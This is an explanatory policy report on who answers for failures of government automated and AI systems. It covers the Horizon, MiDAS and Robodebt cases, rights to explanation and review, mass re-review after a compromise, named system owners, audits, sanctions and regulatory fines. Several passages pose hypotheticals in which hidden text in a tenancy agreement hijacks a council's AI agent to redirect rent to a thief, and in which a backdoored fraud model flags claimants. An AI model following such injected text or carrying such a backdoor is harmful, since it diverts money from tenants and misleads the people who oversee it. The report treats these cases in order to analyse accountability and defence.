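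The Horizon shortfalls came from faulty software, not an attack. But the High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A dishonest employee could have created the same kind of shortfall, and the subpostmaster would have had just as little chance of proving it.

### Reform in 2026

In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, and in March she proposed replacing the presumption with a new test, but she withdrew both amendments. Under the second, courts would still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who campaigned for the subpostmasters, reported that the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to act through court rules.

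Earlier ministers had resisted any change because nearly every criminal case uses computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. They feared delays if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and till worked. In the debate, Arbuthnot answered with examples from Levitt's letter to him: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that criminal courts in all three countries still function.

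A graduated rule would meet much of the ministers' objection. A court could accept an undisputed text message quickly and examine a fraud score in much more detail.

So far the reform has been modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with interested peers, but worried about having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. Its agenda describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so the presumption would probably survive. The change does not appear in the rules the committee made on 29 June. In the US, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended in May further study of a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence.

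Criminal rules wouldn't help Anna dispute the debt in a civil court or benefits tribunal anyway. Arbuthnot asked for the civil rules to change too. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how people could challenge such evidence without proper access to the system it came from, according to Parallel Parliament. That question matters just as much in a tribunal, where claimants often have no lawyer.

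Even well-known failures don't always settle later cases. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a different faulty program called Capture. Lord Beamish estimated in the same debate that fewer than 30 people are seeking to clear their names in Capture cases. The first case to reach the Court of Appeal concerns a woman who has died, and the Post Office was still opposing the appeal in June (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

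### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency treated claimants' silence as evidence of fraud. Its MiDAS system compared claimants' statements with employers' records and, when they didn't match, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, so a $1,000 discrepancy could become a $5,000 debt before interest. According to the claimants' lawsuit, the agency then took people's wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process.

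The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review of about 40,000 such findings, published in 2017, found that 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 findings that an official helped make, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but human involvement did not make the findings reliable.

The state had designed and bought MiDAS, which made bad decisions even though nobody had attacked it. The people accused as a result needed the same remedies as Anna.

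The falsely accused claimants sued the agency in 2015. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they had sued in time, but it counted the deadline from when the state took each person's money, which reduced the number of people who could receive payments. In July 2022 the court held that the claimants could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional rights. SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports that the legislature then set aside $20 million for a settlement. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

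About 3,000 people shared the settlement with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it refunded more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed from them. But *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. The settlement reached fewer than one in thirteen of that number, nearly nine years after the case began. The agency's own review had refunded about $21 million by August 2017, without requiring each person to sue.

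The class action was against the agency, so taxpayers paid for the settlement and the companies that had helped build MiDAS paid nothing towards it. Whether the state could recover the money from those companies depended on its contracts, but this matters little to a claimant as long as the state pays her first.

### Rights to an explanation and a human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed if a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards, or in some cases on the basis of a contract or explicit consent. Where an agency relies on consent or a contract, the person can give their own account, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The UK relaxed its version in 2025 but kept these safeguards for significant automated decisions.

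An agency might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if an official really considers the case, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if an intruder has altered the evidence on the screen.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on many high-risk systems, including decisions in which an official takes part. The affected person can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will probably have little practical use until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

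These rights are much less useful to someone who doesn't know about the compromise. While the thief receives payments in her name, Anna has no refusal to contest and no reason to ask for an explanation. Once the demand arrives, the agency may honestly explain that her face matched and her undeclared salary made her ineligible. If a poisoned model flagged a claimant, the agency would probably list the ordinary features behind the score, because it wouldn't know about the backdoor. A human reviewer who sees the same records may confirm the mistake.

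An explanation is more helpful if it includes the facts the agency relied on and where they came from. Anna, for example, would immediately notice a bank account that isn't hers. But people can only check decisions they know about, so an agency that discovers a compromise should contact everyone whose case went through the affected system. The notice should name the decision and the dates, and offer a review without requiring proof that the attack affected them.

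### Reviewing every decision made during the compromise

Even then, some people won't open the letter or will be too ill to reply. The agency could have a duty to review every decision made during the compromise, whether or not anyone complains. Agencies can fairly object that this is expensive and takes staff away from new claims.

Suppose an intruder had access for 60 days, during which the system decided 40,000 cases. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours, or more than a year for 12 officials. At €40 an hour, that would cost €800,000. Meanwhile, people with new claims would wait longer for money they need.

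The agency can reduce the work by rerunning the cases on a clean version of the system. If 3% of the results change, officials need to examine those 1,200 cases. They could also check a random 3,000 of the other 38,800. If they found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the 38,800 decisions, or roughly 39, were wrong. The two checks would take 2,100 hours and cost €84,000, about a tenth of the cost of the full review.

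This works only if the agency still has the original evidence and a clean version of the system. It could also miss Anna's case, because a clean system might accept the same forged video. To find identity theft, the agency should look for bank accounts or devices that appear in several people's claims.

Officials could reduce the harm from delay by first reviewing the cases of people who are losing money to debt recovery, then refusals, and finally approved payments. Some reviews will show that an honest claimant received too much. If the agency demands that money back, people will be afraid of the review, so it makes sense to recover overpayments only from those who knew they weren't entitled to them.

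If the records are too poor to separate right decisions from wrong ones, the agency may have to cancel all the decisions. In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 welfare debts from its Robodebt scheme. Like MiDAS, Robodebt went wrong through error rather than attack. It estimated people's earnings by averaging their annual income and left them to prove the estimate wrong.

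In May 2024, the UK parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by an Act instead of making each subpostmaster appeal. This probably also cleared some people who had stolen money, which ministers accepted in order to clear the innocent quickly. To limit the harm from this, the government required people claiming compensation under the new scheme to sign a statement that they had not committed the crime.

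## Named officials, auditors and parliaments

The UK parliament cleared the Horizon subpostmasters more than twenty years after the first convictions. Accountability inside government is supposed to work much sooner, by making a particular official answer for a system while there is still time to fix it or switch it off.

### What the owner of a system needs

Suppose a council names its head of housing as the owner of the AI agent that handles help with rent, and a tester shows her that hidden text in a tenancy agreement can redirect a payment. Making her the owner helps only if she can switch the agent off immediately and pay staff to process applications by hand until somebody fixes the flaw. If she can't, she will probably leave it running, because tenants complain about a backlog right away but may not notice a stolen payment for weeks.

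Money is often lacking. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the UK parliament, reported that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk legacy systems had no funding for repairs.

The owner might also decide to keep the agent running for a month while staff phone landlords to check every new bank account. This could be sensible, but she should record the weakness, the alternatives, her reasons and the date when she will reconsider. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the record shows who knew about the weakness and accepted it. It can also protect her, for example if she asked for money to fix the agent and the finance director refused.

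She has an interest in reporting that all is well, so somebody outside her chain of command has to test the system and compare the results with her record. The council's leader then answers to the public, as a minister or agency head would in central government. Leaders can do this only if officials tell them about problems. PM&C found that Australia's incident procedures weren't designed to identify novel cases like the Medicare break-in.

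### Who has to be named

| Rules | Who is named | Whom they answer to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI policy | An accountable official for the agency, and an owner for each AI use in scope | Their agency, which reports to a central one | Agencies can split both roles |
| UK government rules | An accounting officer for the organisation, and a senior responsible owner for each project | Parliament, or only the department for smaller projects | Project owners don't necessarily own the live system |
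| US federal AI policy | A chief AI officer for each agency | The agency's leadership and the White House budget office | The same person promotes AI and can waive safeguards |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | The organisation's management body | The national cyber security authority | The strongest personal sanction excludes public bodies |

Australia has the most detailed rules for individual AI systems. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires each AI use covered by the policy to have an owner, who is named in an internal register alongside the risk ratings before and after safeguards. The owner must monitor the system and assess its impact. If the initial risk is high, the agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires a board or senior executive to oversee the system and review it at least once a year.

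Some Australian systems may not have an owner yet. The policy's new requirements started in June 2026 and the last take effect in December 2026, but agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems already in use. The policy doesn't apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

Agencies can also split an owner's accountability between, for example, a business manager and a technology manager, which is reasonable because few people understand both housing law and prompt injection. The Digital Transformation Agency similarly makes a system owner and an executive sponsor "together responsible" for each use of AI, according to a copy of its AI statement kept by ANU Cybernetics. An agency that shares the role needs to decide in advance which person can switch the system off if the two disagree.

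Outsiders may not learn who the accountable official is. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* reports that in June 2026 Australia's communications regulator stopped identifying which post held this role, though it also gave itself the power to pause or stop AI systems. The tracker uses an AI model to summarise such changes.

In the UK, the accounting officer is the most senior official in a department or agency. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) makes them personally accountable for the organisation's cyber risk, including for proper checks on its suppliers. They must decide how much risk is acceptable, put someone with cyber expertise on the board and appoint a head of information security. If a minister insists on a proposal that the accounting officer considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer can ask for a written direction,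 which makes clear that the minister took the decision.

The plan makes the accounting officer responsible for misconfigured technology and data breaches, and the head of the science and technology department responsible for risks from the widespread adoption of generative AI. This division could cause arguments. A prompt injection could fall under both, because it exploits a weakness common to all language models but does serious damage only if a department gave its agent too much access. The government admits in the plan that "current accountability structures have failed to achieve the right level of resilience". Jamie MacColl of the defence think tank RUSI doubts that the new mechanisms and funding will make a difference (RUSI, *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan*, 2026).

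Individual projects have a senior responsible owner. Since April 2026, owners of major projects have answered personally to parliament, while owners whose projects don't need Treasury approval answer only within their department, according to Government Project Delivery's *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026). Whether a project needs approval depends largely on its cost, although novel or contentious spending needs it too. A fraud model can be cheap to build and still score a million claims, so cost is a poor guide to who should answer for it. An owner may also have left the role before anyone finds a backdoor.

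Even for major projects, parliament depends partly on the government's goodwill. Ministers agreed in 2014 to let committees question these owners about their projects, but did so under the government's own guidance, which parliament had never endorsed (Institute for Government, *The updated guidance on the Osmotherly Rules*).

A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires US federal agencies to have a chief AI officer. Agencies must also apply safeguards such as testing before use and human oversight to "high-impact" AI, and must stop using systems that don't comply. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system by giving written reasons and reporting the waiver to the White House budget office. These waivers create a useful record of accepted risks, but the officer who grants them is also supposed to promote the use of AI.

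Australian government agencies had to appoint chief AI officers by 30 June 2026 to drive AI adoption, while their accountable officials deal with risk. Under the Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS*, different people should hold the two roles "where possible", so a small agency can still combine them.

NIS2 requires managers to approve and oversee their organisation's security measures and to take training. Managers can be liable for breaches, but the directive doesn't change national rules on the liability of officials and politicians. Authorities can temporarily ban the chief executive of a private company that ignores their orders, but this power doesn't cover public administration. NCSC-IE expects the directive to expand management boards' responsibilities in Ireland, which had not yet passed the necessary law when the centre published its assessment.

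### Many hands and the nearest human

Naming an owner is meant to solve what Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), called the problem of many hands. We usually blame someone who caused a harm and was at fault. When many people build and run a system, one person may have made a small mistake, another may have failed to notice it, and a third may have set the deadline that left no time for tests. Each contributed too little to seem responsible for the whole. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faults in its software, its safety design and its manufacturer's handling of complaints.

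Nissenbaum described other barriers to accountability that also arise with AI. People treat software faults as inevitable, as a supplier does when it points out that no model resists every prompt injection. They also blame the computer when something goes wrong. Companies own software while disclaiming liability for it, much as AI suppliers cap their liability in contracts.

Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure can instead fall on the nearest human operator, even if they had little power to prevent it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

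Both accounts can apply to the same failure, even though Nissenbaum's predicts that nobody takes the blame and Elish's that somebody does. Suppose an official approves 400 AI recommendations in a seven-hour day, which allows 63 seconds for each, and one is a hijacked request that sends a tenant's rent to a thief. The model followed hidden text, the supplier gave the agent too much access, a security manager accepted the risk, and a senior manager set the daily target. Nissenbaum's account describes how the failure came about, but an investigator is likely to find the official first, as Elish's account describes, because the approval log contains only the official's name.

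To find out whether the official deserves the blame, the council could give other trained staff the same screen and the same 63 seconds. If they catch only one false request in ten, the official did no worse than others would have. If they catch nine in ten when given ten minutes, the target was the main cause. Reviewing 400 cases for ten minutes each would take nine or ten officials instead of one, so whoever set the target saved about eight salaries and should answer for the effect on the checks.

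The test can also go against the official. If the screen clearly warned that the account didn't belong to the landlord, and most colleagues stopped the payment, the official should have to explain why they approved it. Nissenbaum did not think that sharing a failure excuses everyone, and each person in the chain can be answerable for their own part. Councils could make this easier to judge by recording who set the target, and by regularly sending staff harmless fake requests to measure how many they catch.

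### AI use that no unit is responsible for

Named owners don't help with AI that the organisation doesn't know about. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, July 2026) identifies ten causes of failure from earlier research and checks whether five widely used frameworks deal with them. The frameworks are NIST's frameworks for cyber security and AI risk, the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, and COBIT, which covers IT governance. The table counts the paper's ratings for each cause.

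| Cause of failure | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt AI faster than the organisation changes its rules | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| No unit is responsible for front-line AI use | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Procurement rules don't cover AI | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Weaknesses in suppliers' systems | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Too few security staff for the workload | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Too many false alarms | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Unsanctioned AI use | 0 | 0 | 5 |
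| Data goes to systems abroad | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nobody can explain the AI's decisions | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Staff don't understand AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The second cause is the most useful for understanding accountability. Salahuddin and colleagues argue that front-line employees' use of AI falls outside the formal mandates of the IT, cyber security, legal and procurement departments. A caseworker might, for example, paste a claimant's medical letter into a free chatbot to summarise it. IT didn't install the chatbot, procurement didn't buy it, nobody asked the lawyers, and the security team can't see it. The head of the agency still has to account for the leak, even though nobody was assigned to prevent it.

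The study is conceptual, with no interviews or case studies, and the ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Some ratings don't match the text. The table rates all five frameworks as partial on the lack of a responsible unit, but the text describes that problem as "unaddressed" by all of them. The study also gives NIST's AI framework a full rating for explaining decisions and credits it with an "Explain" function, but the framework's only functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, as the study states a few lines earlier. The framework does treat explainability as a feature of trustworthy AI, but that is weaker support for a full rating. The study's list of causes is therefore more useful than its scores. An agency could, for example, use the list as a set of questions to ask about itself.

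There is better evidence that unsanctioned use is common, though little of it comes from government. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by UpGuard, a security company that sells products to address the risks of unsanctioned use. In the survey, more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms.

NCSC-IE surveyed public bodies, but only 12 of the 77 people it invited replied (16%). They came from eight government departments and four agencies. Eleven were concerned about unsanctioned AI use, seven of them very concerned. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share who are concerned could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%, and people who worry about AI security may have been more likely to reply.

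Nine of those 12 organisations had policies and some basic security controls. NCSC-IE says few had monitoring designed for AI, but doesn't give a number. About seven planned to try new AI systems within a year, while only three planned to introduce new security controls. Only two mentioned unclear internal policies and governance as a challenge, so most of those who worried about unsanctioned use apparently didn't think the problem was a lack of clear rules.

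A ban is hard to enforce without monitoring, and staff with a heavy caseload may move to their own phones, where the agency can see even less. In half of the Irish organisations, only some staff had access to cloud-based language models. Giving everyone an approved tool would remove one reason to use an unapproved one. It would also make a specific unit responsible for the tool, its logs and its supplier.

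### What auditors found

Owners tend to be optimistic about the security of their own systems. *Government cyber resilience* (UK National Audit Office, January 2025) drew on independent reviews of 58 critical government systems, which found significant gaps, including several basic controls at a low level of maturity. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. A year later the UK government accepted that it would miss its target of making all public bodies resilient to known attacks by 2030.

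Auditors have also begun to examine AI itself. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office found that the tax office's arrangements for governing AI were only partly effective. About three quarters of the AI models in use there had no completed data ethics assessment. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported that recorded uses of generative AI at selected federal agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year, and that officials struggled to keep their policies on appropriate use up to date.

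Australia's AI Review Committee, set up in June 2026 to advise agencies on risky uses of AI, is less independent. Its six senior officials include the Privacy Commissioner, whose office is independent, and a deputy commissioner of the tax office that the auditors had criticised. GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026) reports that the committee's advice isn't binding, and that it looks at serious incidents only after the agency has completed its own response. Its reviews may help other agencies avoid the same mistake, but they come too late to stop an agency from mishandling its response.

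Auditors can't order anyone to fix a system either. In the UK they report to parliament, where the Public Accounts Committee can question the accounting officer and the government has to reply. This creates pressure but doesn't guarantee results, as the Department for Work and Pensions' 38 years of qualified accounts show. Victims of a breach can later rely on ignored warnings in court, as those affected by the US personnel office breach did with the inspector general's reports.

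### What happened to the people in charge

Publicly confirmed attacks on governments' own AI systems are rare, so the evidence on sanctions comes mostly from ordinary IT:

| Case | What went wrong | Effect on the organisation | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Hackers stole background-check records | Congressional investigation, and a settlement with victims | The director resigned, and the chief information officer retired just before a hearing |
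| Swedish Transport Agency, 2017 | Outsourcing gave foreign technicians without security clearance access to sensitive data | Government inquiry | The director-general lost her post and paid a fine of 70,000 kronor; two ministers left the government |
| SingHealth, Singapore, 2018 | Hackers copied the data of 1.5 million patients | Public inquiry, and fines of S$1 million shared with its IT provider | The IT provider dismissed two employees and imposed financial penalties on its chief executive and other managers |
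| UK Electoral Commission, 2021–22 | Hackers reached the details of about 40 million voters | Published reprimand | No reported dismissals |

In the Swedish case, the director-general had formally decided to depart from security rules to keep the outsourcing on schedule, and the record of that decision made it clear who had accepted the risk. In Singapore, the penalties applied to the chief executive as well as the staff who had handled the incident badly, which is fairer than punishing only the employees closest to the incident.

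Sanctions often come too late. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which failed without being attacked, was the subject of a royal commission. In 2024, after the commission, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had between them breached the code of conduct 97 times. The former officials, including two department heads, could not be formally sanctioned because they had left the public service.

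### Who pays when a regulator fines a public body

EU countries can decide whether public bodies pay fines under the GDPR. Germany generally exempts them, while Ireland caps most such fines at €1 million. Since 2022 the UK's data protection regulator has mostly issued public reprimands to public bodies and kept fines for the worst cases. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing the details of about 9,500 officers and staff. Without this policy, the fine would have been £5.6 million.

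Opponents of fines point out that the officials responsible don't pay them. A fine on a UK government department mostly moves public money back to the Treasury. A fine on a police force or a council leaves it less to spend on services, which may further harm the people whose data leaked. Supporters reply that managers care about their budgets even when the money isn't their own, and that a company would be fined for the same failure. In March 2025 the UK regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack, although it had only reprimanded the Electoral Commission for a breach that affected far more people.

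It is hard to deter agencies with fines. Suppose an agency saves £400,000 a year by not monitoring its AI systems, and this creates a 10% chance each year of a breach that leads to a fine. A fine of £750,000 has an expected cost of £75,000 a year, so the agency still saves money. The fine would have to exceed £4 million to make monitoring the less expensive option, and a fine that large would seriously damage services.

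Publicity may therefore matter more than money. When the UK regulator reviewed its policy in 2024, central government departments reported that reprimands had led to improvements, but many other public bodies barely knew about the policy. A reprimand may do little to deter a small council that few journalists follow.

A regulator can also order an organisation to change what it does. In June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its use of facial matching for the country's public services card, and ordered it to stop processing the face data within nine months unless it found a valid legal basis. The case was about the system's legal basis, not a security failure. An order to stop processing data puts much more pressure on an agency than a fine worth a tiny share of its budget. It can also harm claimants if the agency has no other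 way to serve them. That is a good reason to set a deadline instead of switching the system off the same day, unless an attacker still has access to it.
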